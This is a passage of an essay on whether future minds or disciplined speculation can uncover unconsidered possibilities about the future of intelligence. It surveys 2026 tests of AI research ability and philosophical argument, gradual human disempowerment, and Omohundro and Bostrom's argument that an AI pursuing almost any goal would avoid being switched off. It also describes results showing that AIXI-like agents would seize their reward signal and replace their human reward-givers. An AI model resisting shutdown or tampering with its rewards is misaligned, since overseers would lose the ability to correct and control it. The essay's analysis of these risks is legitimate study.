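Another objection is that stronger successors help only if their aims are good. Tomasik thinks the biggest danger in leaving questions to the future is that later minds may not care about what we care about. He expects them to be intelligent, because competition favours intelligence, but he wants "more wisdom" too. He therefore hopes to pass on present values in broad outline, leaving open the details that greater understanding might change. It is hard to decide what belongs in that outline. The medieval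 altruist would certainly have included the Christian faith, and would probably see today's secular societies as successors that had gone badly wrong.

People whose values differ from the majority's also worry that a wiser majority would still act against those values. For example, those who care mainly about preventing suffering worry that it might spread life through space, and suffering with it. Tomasik takes this worry seriously but expects wiser people to be more willing to compromise with minorities.

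Greaves and MacAskill discuss the problem of aims when considering a national fund that would save money until someone found a good way to help the far future. Such long-term saving has some precedent in Benjamin Franklin, who invested £1,000 for each of Boston and Philadelphia in 1790. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. Greaves and MacAskill accept that a future government might misuse the money, but think investment returns would make up for the risk. Even a 90% chance of misuse over a century comes to only about 2% a year, whereas investments such as shares and housing have historically returned about 7% a year after inflation.

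This comparison assumes that misused money does no harm. Suppose the fund earns 3% a year, so that £1 grows to about £19 in a century. If there is a 10% chance that the government then in control has the right aims, the expected amount spent well is £1.90, more than the original pound. But the expected amount spent by a government with the wrong aims is about £17. If each of those pounds does even a ninth as much harm as a well-spent pound does good, the fund achieves nothing on average. A higher return doesn't help, because it increases both amounts in the same proportion. The fund's value therefore depends mostly on keeping it under a government with the right aims, which Greaves and MacAskill hope to do by writing its mission into the constitution.

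Trying to keep some options open may close others. Money saved for later can't pay for something that has to happen now, and a world government strong enough to prevent every irreversible step might itself be impossible to remove. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time or travel through space for even longer, but it can hover only briefly before it runs out of fuel. If humanity is in a similar position, it can't stop to think without using up some of its options.

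Some people reply that one can at least choose acts with few side effects, such as saving money privately or doing research and sharing it selectively. These acts are less likely to backfire badly, but even small acts may have large effects. Bostrom suggests that a secretary who sets up a useful mailing list for Oxford's computer science department may make the world worse in expectation by slightly speeding up AI. Nobody can keep every option open, so people still have to decide which options matter most, and that requires some view of what the future should be like.

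### Whether machines could be the successors

Tomasik thinks some of these questions are beyond human understanding and that answering them will eventually require artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He would rather nobody built it, because it might cause suffering, but he expects that people will and wants them to do so carefully. To be wiser successors, machines would have to think of things that people have missed and recognise which of them are important. Several tests in 2026 measured parts of these abilities.

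In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of existing research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted its score for the others to see before trying again.

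The method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. For example, raising a result from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The agents had to do well on several tests at once, so Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which drops more than an ordinary average when any one score is low. Scores of 0.5 and 0.02 have a geometric mean of 0.1 and an ordinary average of 0.26.

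Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for the same tests. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

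Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving human ideas to the agents. They ran 30 searches that each started from a researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents gained nothing measurable from a human starting point on these problems. They still depended on earlier human research, because the agents in both groups began by reading it.

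The agents mostly stuck to well-known approaches. Of their proposals for reducing sycophancy, 98% used the same basic technique, which built on an earlier paper, and 95% of those for reducing power seeking belonged to one family of methods. In separate runs, Chen and colleagues rejected any proposal that an AI judge found too familiar. This raised the winning method's novelty score, also given by an AI judge, from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The researchers' own ideas scored 36 and 41. In a broader test of behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

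All this novelty was in how to solve problems that people had already chosen, using tests that people had also chosen. If the small models had an eleventh fault that nobody had noticed, the agents could not have got credit for finding it. Chen and colleagues recognise that agents have nothing to improve against when a fault has no test, and they suggest training a forecaster to predict the new faults of one generation of models from what people knew about earlier generations. That would come much closer to testing whether a machine can find what people have not yet conceived, provided the forecaster hadn't already read about the faults.

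AI models have done worse at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score AI-written proposals for safety research, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then score the proposals again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that other researchers would prefer the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred it 60% of the time, or in about 55 of the 92 pairs, compared with about 46 expected by chance.

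Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Being good at other work therefore doesn't seem to guarantee good judgement of research. But with so few pairs, luck can easily move a score by several points. The test also measures agreement with experts, so a model would lose marks for noticing a serious flaw that every researcher had missed.

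Models are improving at a related skill, judging philosophical arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) compares models' ratings of 1,461 arguments with those of human researchers, and also tests whether the models' beliefs are consistent and whether they can reason about decision theory. On a combined scale where random guessing scores 0, the best model scored 73.6, and Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, which suggests that models may soon be good critics of existing arguments. Cooper and colleagues can also ask a model to write a new argument, but the index does not yet include that task.

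*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests invention more directly. Six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compares with papers that people published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, those whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that the models were not generally finding good ideas that people had overlooked.

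This is evidence that most of the unusual ideas were weak. It is less informative about the rare ideas that change a field, because experts often misjudge them. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift for decades.

None of these tests shows that machines cannot have new concepts. They cover AI research and philosophical argument, where a good idea can be slow or impossible to confirm. Cooper and colleagues cite METR's finding that AI agents were exceptionally strong on problems where they could easily try many approaches and check their progress. Machines are therefore likely to outdo people first on questions whose answers someone can check, which excludes judgements about what would make the next million years go well.

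### When the successor makes people redundant

Leaving questions to human successors usually keeps options open, but leaving them to machines may not. Handing decisions to machines might be the best way to find missing considerations, but it might also be irreversible. In their account of gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence largely because institutions need them. Once machines run those institutions, people may be unable to take the decisions back, even if someone discovers a crucial consideration in favour of doing so.

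People could try to keep machines as advisers and make the decisions themselves, but cost makes this hard to maintain. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4. They imagine people choosing what to measure and refining the agents' best methods, but a company in a hurry could skip both steps.

Relying on advice may also weaken people's ability to judge it. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, warned that organisations were turning to language models for help with uncertain decisions despite little evidence that the models were good at them. If users can't easily see errors, they come to trust the tool, check it less and lose practice at reasoning for themselves, which makes later errors harder to spot. Models have since improved a great deal, but better advice could speed up this process by giving people fewer reasons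 to check.

How much this matters depends on why someone wants wiser successors. Someone who only wants the best possible future could accept people becoming redundant as long as the machines have good aims, but would be relying on a judgement about those aims that nobody may be able to correct later. Someone who wants people to keep a say would let the machines search for new considerations but leave the decisions to humans, even if this slowed progress. For much the same reason, Bostrom hoped that the first project to build advanced AI would be years ahead of its rivals, so that it could slow down near the end and add safety measures.

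People can keep control of the decisions only if they can understand what the machines find. They could understand a possibility no one had yet thought of once a machine explained it, and some researchers have already tried teaching people concepts taken from machines. If people were unable to conceive of a possibility at all, they would have to rely on the machine's judgment, and the machine would in effect be making the decision.

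## The view that disciplined speculation can reach truths

People who favour disciplined speculation about the future of intelligence argue that someone has to propose possibilities before there is evidence for them, because an idea can be tested only after someone has thought of it. Greek philosophers proposed atoms in the fifth century BC, but physicists found decisive evidence for them only in the early twentieth century, with experiments that would have made no sense to anyone who had never heard of atoms. Supporters of speculation would rather start now than leave the work to wiser successors, and they have several methods for making their guesses less arbitrary.

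### What speculation is for

The philosopher Peter Achinstein's book *Speculation* (2018) asks when scientists are entitled to speculate. In *Scientific Speculation* (2019), he describes speculating as "introducing assumptions without knowing that there is evidence for those assumptions". Schindler's review of the book, also titled *Speculation*, sets out three views that Achinstein rejects. Newton claimed that scientists should not speculate at all, though he did it himself. William Whewell and Karl Popper allowed speculation as long as scientists test it, and Paul Feyerabend put no limits on it.

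Achinstein objects that the second view doesn't specify how long scientists may wait for the test. Metapsychology's review of the book mentions atomic theory, which took many centuries to produce results. Achinstein thinks the right standard varies with what a speculator knows and wants to achieve. Schindler finds him disappointingly unclear about the standards.

An earlier paper by Achinstein, *What to Do If You Want to Defend a Theory You Cannot Prove*, gives a more specific account, describing how the physicist James Clerk Maxwell argued in 1875 for the existence of molecules, which nobody could then observe. Maxwell started with reasons that did not depend on his theory's success. Experiments had shown that heat is a form of energy, and a hot body gives off heat even when still, so the energy had to come from the motion of parts too small to see. He then derived known results, such as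 the law relating a gas's pressure to its volume. Next he developed the theory further than anyone could check. His formula for how many molecules move at each speed could not be tested directly until the twentieth century.

Finally, Maxwell listed what the theory got wrong. It takes more heat to warm a gas at constant pressure than at constant volume, and the theory implied that the ratio between the two should be 1.66 if molecules were points and at most 1.33 if they could vibrate. The measured ratio for several common gases was 1.4. Explaining this required quantum mechanics, which nobody in 1875 had conceived. By working out his speculation in numbers, Maxwell had found that an idea was missing, though he couldn't tell what it was.

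Achinstein also counts as speculation some assumptions that nobody believes. In 1855, Maxwell described magnetic fields as if they were an imaginary fluid because he already had the mathematics for fluids. Haufe (2019), in *Speculation*, another review with that title, objects that this is no more a speculation than Shakespeare's decision to make Hamlet a prince. The distinction is useful for thinking about the far future. Hardly anyone expects a superintelligence to turn everything into paperclips, but the example makes a point about goals easier to follow, so it is closer to Maxwell's fluid than to a forecast.

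The philosopher Adrian Currie judges a speculation mainly by what it helps people find out. It might open up a new field, suggest an experiment, show that something is possible or connect facts that had seemed unrelated. Suppose a leaf-eating animal died out at about the time grassland replaced forest. The guess that this change killed it off connects the two events, and palaeontologists can check whether other leaf-eaters declined too. The guess is useful even if it is false. Evidence still matters to Currie when the speculation's purpose requires it. The purpose here requires it because a guess that contradicted everything known about the animal would not connect the two events.

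Currie's standard suits the far future because nobody can wait a thousand years to see whether a speculation was true. It also counts against much speculation. Currie discusses a complaint about a museum display of *Tyrannosaurus rex* fighting *Triceratops*, a scene that artists had painted for generations without evidence that it ever happened. The display gave visitors a picture they already had, and stories about robot armies may likewise repeat a picture of AI that people already have.

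### What physical law permits

Eric Drexler, an American engineer who popularised nanotechnology, uses the term "exploratory engineering" for using known physical laws to work out what future technology could do. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) presents it as a way of finding a lower bound on future abilities. One of Drexler's main examples is the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. According to Fourmilab's review of a book by Drexler, Tsiolkovsky had shown by 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit, although he did not know how to build the engines or the fuel tanks.

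Tsiolkovsky's equation makes a rocket's gain in speed equal to its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of *M*/*m*, where *M* is the rocket's mass with fuel and *m* its mass without. Reaching orbit takes a gain of about 9.4 kilometres per second, allowing for gravity and air resistance, and burning hydrogen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. *M*/*m* then has to be about 8.5, so fuel must make up 88% of the rocket's mass, and such a rocket is very hard to build. But if the rocket has two stages that each supply half the speed, and drops the first when it is empty, each stage needs a ratio of only about 2.9.

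No later discovery could have made this rocket impossible unless the physics behind it was wrong. Someone might think of a better way to reach orbit, but that would only raise the lower bound on what is possible. Exploratory engineering is therefore unusually robust to possibilities no one has conceived, since they can add to its findings but rarely invalidate them.

Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard give another example in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that known physics would allow someone to write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. A similar argument applies to minds. Signals travel along human nerves at little more than 100 metres per second, and through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second.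 Physics therefore permits minds whose parts communicate more than a million times faster than ours, though we can't infer from this what such minds would think.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) discuss the objection that a single hidden error could make a whole design unworkable. If a design has 20 essential parts and each has a 95% chance of working, the chance that they all work is about 36%. But an exploratory engineer doesn't have to commit to one design. With two options for each part, the chance that every part has at least one that works is about 95%. This calculation assumes the options are independent, and a mistake about the underlying physics could ruin both. *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, which is critical of Drexler's designs, accepts that they do not obviously break physical laws but expects difficulties in making them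 work.

Physical law also gives little idea of when anything will happen. When Senator Al Gore asked Drexler what advances to expect by 2010, Drexler replied that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how fast a research programme would progress. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, guessed that engineers had come 10 to 30% of the way to full nanotechnology in 27 years. At that pace, the rest would take roughly another 60 to 240 years. Hanson thought Drexler's physics was just as compatible with progress ten times slower. A commenter replied that intelligent machines might greatly speed up progress, in which case the date also depends on the future of intelligence.

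Hanson also complains that Drexler went beyond his method when he wrote about society. Drexler expected cheap manufacturing to leave people with little reason to fight over resources, but Hanson says most economists doubt that people ever stop wanting more. Drexler has been modest about the method itself. His lecture was announced in Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013) as answering "a limited yet illuminating range of questions". That range does not include whether people will still be needed, because physics might show that machines could do every job, but not whether anyone would let them.

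### Aims that many minds would share

One problem with the chess argument is that nobody knows what future minds will want. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and later Nick Bostrom tried to work around this by looking for aims that would help with almost any goal.

Suppose an AI's goal is to prove a theorem, and it has a 60% chance of succeeding if it keeps running. If people switch it off, there is a 10% chance that someone else will prove the theorem. The AI then has a reason to avoid being switched off, and would have the same reason if its goal were to make paperclips or cure a disease. Omohundro and Bostrom argue similarly that a very wide range of minds would have reasons to protect their goals from change, become more capable and acquire resources. Nobody needs to know the final goal to make this argument, so it should hold even for goals that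 no human has conceived.

The argument assumes that the mind pursues a goal consistently and can foresee the results of its actions. A mind made of many competing parts might not, and a mind whose goal was to obey its owner might want to be switched off when told. Stronger reasons can also outweigh a reason to do something. Most people have a reason to get richer, yet many turn down better-paid jobs. The argument also concerns ends rather than means, so it doesn't list the ways a superintelligence might get resources.

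Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe a more exact version, which starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent. The agent considers every possible universe that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones a higher probability, updates these probabilities as it observes more, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build the original AIXI, because it would require infinite computation, but researchers can prove things about finite versions.

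In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take control of their own reward signal rather than earn rewards as intended. In experiments in the 1950s, rats that could stimulate their brains' reward circuits by pressing a lever kept pressing it and neglected to eat. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that gets its rewards from people would try to replace them with a mechanism that gives rewards more reliably. People would then no longer be needed even for their approval, a kind of redundancy that economists rarely consider.

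These results are useful in Currie's sense because they led to further research. Hibbard found in 2012 that an agent would avoid seizing its own reward signal if it knew something about its environment in advance, had a goal rather than a reward to maximise, and the goal referred to its model of the world. Dewey proposed agents that would learn from evidence what people value. Nobody could have looked for either solution before someone had conceived of the problem.

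The relevance of these results to real machines is less certain. Muehlhauser and Hibbard mention that some experts doubt approximating AIXI will lead to human-level AI, and the leading systems of 2026 have a very different design. But developers use rewards to train those systems too, so the problem of an agent interfering with its rewards is not confined to AIXI.

### Where technology might stop

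One can also start from the endpoint of technological progress instead of following progress forward. In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Vinding asks what would follow if technology improved until it reached physical limits. He thinks this has perhaps more than a 10% chance of happening, because minds with goals will usually want more efficient ways of reaching them, and people have improved their technology for thousands of years without an overall plan.

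The end of progress may be closer than it sounds, at least in computing. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer about 10^40 times as powerful as the computers of the time. Closing that gap would take about 133 doublings, or 250 years at one doubling every 23 months. Vinding takes this as a rough upper limit if progress continues at its current rate and physicists are right about the limits.

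One objection is that physicists may be wrong, and undiscovered physics might allow far more. Vinding replies that minds would presumably discover and exhaust those possibilities too, and that "no limits at all" is a bolder claim than "some limits". This is a good argument that limits exist, but it doesn't support the figure of 250 years, which depends on knowing where those limits are.

If the limits are real, advanced civilisations with different origins might end up with very similar technology. Eyes evolved independently several times, and people invented farming and writing separately in different parts of the world, although under looser constraints than the limits of physics would impose. Civilisations could still differ in how much space they control, what they know, which programs they run and what they value. Vinding suggests that knowledge of other advanced civilisations might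 become especially valuable, because they would be the main threat to a civilisation that had mastered everything else. He offers this as a conjecture, and it depends on several further assumptions, including that other civilisations are within reach.

Vinding also concludes that if technology will reach the same final state anyway, people who care about the long run may do more good by improving values and institutions than by speeding up invention. But the order in which inventions arrive could decide whose values survive. If machines replace workers and officials before institutions have adapted, people may lose the chance to improve those institutions. Vinding's method removes one large unknown, the final state of technology, but leaves open what the minds using it will want. That matters far more to anyone hoping that humans will still have a place.

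### Lists and what they can refute

In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo points out that people tend to make the mistake of imagining artificial general intelligence arriving in a world much like the present one, though almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed by then. He listed changes that might come first and could matter, so that people could check their reasoning against them. To compile the list, he brainstormed, asked other people and searched existing lists, including Wikipedia's page on emerging technologies and the projects of DARPA, a US military research agency. The list ranges from cheap energy and solar storms to software that can complete a programmer's code.

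Suppose someone argues that governments will be able to control AI because only a few factories can make the chips. Kokotajlo's list includes that concentration of factories, but also nanotechnology that would let people make complex products almost anywhere. If small workshops could make the chips, this method of control would fail. The person might not have considered that possibility without the list, and can now estimate how likely it is or look for a method that would work either way.

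Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal also made a button that draws a random future from the list, using probabilities the user chooses. Some of the futures seemed too crazy to Kokotajlo, and he concluded that his probabilities were probably too high. He may have been right, but a long list should produce strange futures anyway. If 40 independent changes each have a 20% chance of happening, eight will happen on average, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 7,500. A future may seem normal only because nobody has filled in the details.

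However, the button treats the changes as independent, which they aren't. If two changes each have a probability of 0.3, the chance of both is 0.09 when they are unrelated but can be as high as 0.3 when they have the same cause. Kokotajlo suggests drawing only the next five years, revising the probabilities based on what happened, and then drawing the next five. This makes the results more coherent but still can't produce anything that isn't on the list.

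*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists challenges that rapid progress in AI could bring, including takeover by AI, destructive weapons, concentration of power, permanent lock-in of values, the treatment of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, new competitive pressures, damage to people's ability to work out what is true, and the use of sudden abundance. The last entry is "unknown unknowns", and the entry on weapons also allows for technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated. If nobody has yet imagined most future technologies, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, the named entries could leave out most of what matters.

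An incomplete list of problems can still refute the claim that only one problem matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against a version of this claim, which says that people need only make superintelligence share their aims because it could then solve every other problem. One counterexample is enough to refute this, even if they have missed many other problems. They point out that an agreement to share power may be possible only before anyone knows who will have it, so people can't leave it to a superintelligence that arrives afterwards.

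The same list could not show that a plan is safe, because it would have to include every serious danger. If someone checks a plan against 50 possible changes and finds no problem, how reassuring that is depends on how much the list leaves out. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond by recommending general preparations, such as better decision-making and a readiness to adapt, alongside specific ones for the dangers they can name.

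### Searching the blank spaces

Brainstorming depends on what happens to occur to people. In Sinclair-Desgagné (2023), in *Mining for Unknown Unknowns*, the economist Bernard Sinclair-Desgagné proposes a more systematic search, using a branch of mathematics called formal concept analysis. It starts with a table of things and their attributes. His own example uses letters, but a detective in 1925 might have made this one:

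| | Unique to one person | Often left at crime scenes | Inherited in a known pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Yes | Yes | |
| Eye colour | | | Yes |
| Blood | | Yes | Yes |

In this kind of analysis, a "concept" is a set of things together with all the attributes they share, where nothing else in the table has all of those attributes. Fingerprints and blood form a concept with "often left at crime scenes". Sinclair-Desgagné looks for the same pattern among the table's blanks, which mark the attributes a thing lacks. Eye colour and blood both lack "unique to one person", so they form what he calls an anti-concept. The detective would then ask whether any of these things might have the missing attribute after all.

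At least two of the table's four blanks point to things that turned out to be possible. Blood does contain something that distinguishes one person from nearly everyone else, and DNA fingerprinting relies on it. Forensic scientists can also now often predict a suspect's eye colour from DNA left at the scene. In 1925 the detective would have known nothing about DNA's role, but could have asked a biologist the right question.

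Sinclair-Desgagné proves that whenever a discovery links an old thing to an old attribute, the link lies inside an anti-concept. This is less surprising than he suggests, because a link can be new only if its place in the table was blank. The theorem shows where to search but not which blanks are worth filling. The example also makes the method look better than it is, because someone who already knew about DNA fingerprinting chose the columns. A detective without that knowledge might have listed the evidence's colour, weight and smell instead.

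The number of possible anti-concepts also becomes a problem in larger tables. A table with 40 things and 40 attributes has 1,600 spaces. If 1,200 are blank, the table could have as many as 40 billion anti-concepts, according to a formula Sinclair-Desgagné cites. Real tables would usually have far fewer, and he suggests using probabilities to decide which to examine first, but he accepts that nobody yet knows whether the method will be fruitful in practice.

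Some discoveries also add new rows and columns to the table. In Sinclair-Desgagné's example, a discovery creates six new links, and only one of them connects an old thing to an old attribute. The other five involve two new things and a new attribute. He hopes that following up the one link will lead people to the rest. This might work in his example, because one of the new things also has that old attribute.

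In a table about the future of intelligence, the rows could be kinds of minds and organisations, such as people, animals, companies and AI systems. The columns could be attributes such as "can suffer", "can make copies of itself", "can own property" and "grows old". The blank cells would include companies that can suffer and voters who can copy themselves before an election. AI could fill in enormous tables like this with little effort. Deciding which blanks matter is harder, and the best models were still well behind human experts in the 2026 tests of research judgement. The table would also never include a possibility that people cannot conceive, because they have to understand every row and column.

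### When an "if" becomes a "now"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann accused people writing about the ethics of nanotechnology of quietly turning an "if" into a "now". It is reasonable to say that if scientists could ever stop people ageing, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. But some people drop the condition and treat anyone who doubts today's research into ageing as an accomplice to murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

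The speculative methods mostly produce conclusions of the form "this could happen" or "if this happened, that would follow", and people can easily mistake such a conclusion for a sufficient reason to act. For example, if machines will one day settle other stars, whoever shapes the first of them may influence what happens across the galaxy. Whether shaping them is the most urgent job in the world also depends on how likely the settlement is and whether anything people do today would still have an effect by then.

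One remedy is to keep the "if" in the calculation by weighting a possible problem by its probability. Suppose a future problem would matter 1,000 units if it arose and has a 2% chance of arising. Its weight is 20, so a present problem worth 50 should come first. Nordmann's critics could say that a careful speculator does no more than this. But people who think unawareness makes such probabilities arbitrary will not accept the 2%, and a speculator who can't defend that number has no protection against the temptation to forget the "if".

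Vivid detail can make a less probable event easier to believe. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Other forecasters estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would also break down. Both events together can't be more likely than the break alone, yet the average estimate was 0.47% for both and 0.14% for the break alone. The invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

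Stories about AI are open to the same error. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people will have little influence over the economy by 2150. A writer adds that the loss of influence begins when machines take over law firms, which has a 20% chance given that the loss occurs. The writer then adds a failed treaty, which has a 50% chance given both earlier claims. The complete story has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 3%. It is a tenth as probable as the original claim, but it will probably convince more readers.

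Detail is useful because working it out can expose a theory's faults, as it did for Maxwell. A speculator can also limit the harm detail does by telling several stories. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 30%, and five mutually exclusive stories lead to it, each with a probability of 3%. Together they account for 15 of the 30 percentage points, and the other 15 belong to routes that nobody has described. It would be a mistake to treat the most vivid story as the forecast, or to think that blocking all five would remove the danger.

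Nordmann also objected that ethical attention is too scarce to waste on incredible futures. In *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008), the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that refusing to discuss speculative cases would leave people unprepared for some important ones. She also thought such discussions help people work out what they value, which they need to know before deciding which technologies to pursue. Someone who considers whether they would want to live for 500 years may learn something about what they want from an ordinary life, even if nobody ever lives that long.

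Roache's reply shows that some speculation is worthwhile, but not how much. People can discover what they value without a thousand papers on the same unlikely future. Speculation can also misdirect attention more easily when the speculators gain from it, and this concern is a large part of the most recent criticism.

Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that speculation about AI owes too much to science fiction and to companies that profit from big promises. He thinks science fiction makes certain ideas attractive whether or not they are sound, and crowds out alternatives. Some fiction may avoid this. Polak and Krzanowski (2022), in *Stanisław Lem's Visions of a Technological Future*, think Lem's did by treating stories as thought experiments. Grba also complains that scholars of existential risk prefer to study AI rather than disasters for which there is plenty of evidence.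 He criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell for imagining that people might one day hand critical tasks to machines they can't control, while ignoring the flawed systems that institutions already rely on.

Some of Grba's objections are weaker. He argues that software built to pursue one goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom's argument about shared aims doesn't require it to, because a machine could seek control as a means to the goal it already has. Grba also argues that Bostrom simply assumes that superintelligence is possible. Superintelligence is still speculative, but machines now do a large share of the work of inventing their successors.

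The complaint about attention is hardest to answer when a speculation, such as Vinding's conjecture about rival civilisations, has no connection with anything people can study now. But Kulveit and colleagues' account of how people might gradually lose their influence starts with employers and governments replacing people with machines, which researchers can measure today. Someone who studies what happens to workers when a company automates its offices examines one of Grba's present problems and also tests the first step of that account.

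## How far human imagination reaches

People can find a new possibility by speculating only if the human mind can conceive of it. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether there are possibilities that humans cannot conceive of, or only ones they have not yet conceived of. Psychologists have tested how people imagine things they have never encountered, and machines have recently produced ideas that humans can try to learn.

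### Whether people can understand every explanation

Deutsch thinks nobody can predict future knowledge, but that people could understand all of it once somebody had found it. He calls people "universal explainers". He told Nautilus that beings on other planets might count as people too, and he would include an AI that could create explanations. In his view, even a superintelligence would have no kind of idea that humans couldn't understand.

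David Deutsch bases his argument on computing. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, and as far as anyone knows it can simulate any physical process. Humans can follow a program's steps themselves, so a greater mind could differ from theirs only in speed and memory, and machines can provide people with more of both. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes him comparing this to the way people have long used pencil and paper, and citing Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

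One commenter there objects that no brain has infinite memory, so the limit on its size also limits which ideas it can have. Another thinks the understanding would belong to the person and the pencil together, and mentions the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language. Einstein's pencil helped because he could read back what he had written and go on thinking with it. A pencil would not help with an idea whose shortest useful summary was still too long to think with.

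Deutsch could reply that people may one day enlarge their brains. The commenter who brought up Searle accepts that someone with an enlarged brain might understand anything, but doubts that this person could explain it all to their earlier self, any more than an adult could explain the mathematics of semiconductors to a kindergartner. So Deutsch's claim could be true of people's distant descendants without being true of anyone alive today.

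The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. David Deutsch thinks this is no better than explaining thunder by the moods of a god. The science journalist John Horgan sides with Rees in *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, published in Scientific American. He argues that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes, and that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, not because it makes sense to them.

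Quantum mechanics seems a poor example for Horgan, though. People invented the theory with brains that evolved without any use for it, and universities teach it to twenty-year-olds. Physicists still disagree about what it means, but they can state the rival interpretations and argue about them, which no chimpanzee can do. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* adds Deutsch's point that an idea doesn't have to feel natural for people to know it. For example, people know the Earth is round even though it doesn't feel round.

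### McGinn's closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in a 1989 paper on consciousness that some theories may be permanently beyond human understanding. McGinn calls a mind closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead to that theory. Some things closed to a rat are open to a monkey, and some closed to a monkey are open to us. He sees no reason to assume that everything is open to humans.

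He thinks the link between brain and consciousness is one of the things humans can't understand. Something about the brain must explain consciousness, and he doesn't think it is anything magical. But people can't find it through introspection, which reveals experiences and not the brain. They can't find it by examining the brain either, because that reveals only things in space, such as cells and electric currents, and reasoning from those leads only to more things of the same sort.

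The last step of McGinn's argument is the weakest. Physicists started from instrument readings and arrived at curved space-time, which resembles nothing anyone has seen. McGinn could say that they got there by stretching familiar images, but he needs a reason why no amount of stretching could explain consciousness. The lack of success so far isn't much of a reason, since people took more than 2,000 years to find decisive evidence for atoms.

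Daniel Dennett, another philosopher of mind, objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey has no questions about electrons, so it never tries and fails to understand them. People can at least ask how a brain produces consciousness. McGinn can answer that being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer. That is true, but he still has no example of a creature that could ask a precise question but was by nature unable to understand the answer.

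Deutsch makes a more general argument, according to *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, that anything beyond a barrier to understanding would affect things on this side of it. If relativity had been unknowable, people could not have understood falling apples or the orbits of planets. On this argument, a barrier anywhere would put all knowledge out of reach.

People can know a great deal about a world that contains something they don't understand, as the history of astronomy shows. In 1859 Le Verrier, who had helped to find Neptune, reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. The unexplained part is about 43 seconds of arc a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. He proposed another unseen planet, which doesn't exist, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with curved space-time. For more than fifty years, Newton's theory had got one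 small number wrong because it lacked that concept, while its other predictions remained excellent.

If something no one could conceive of affected people's lives, they might notice the effects and conclude that they were missing an idea. Maxwell did this when the measured specific heats of gases disagreed with his theory. Le Verrier also noticed a measurable discrepancy, in Mercury's orbit, but he explained it with an undiscovered planet, a kind of thing he already knew about.

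### Questions that people have not asked

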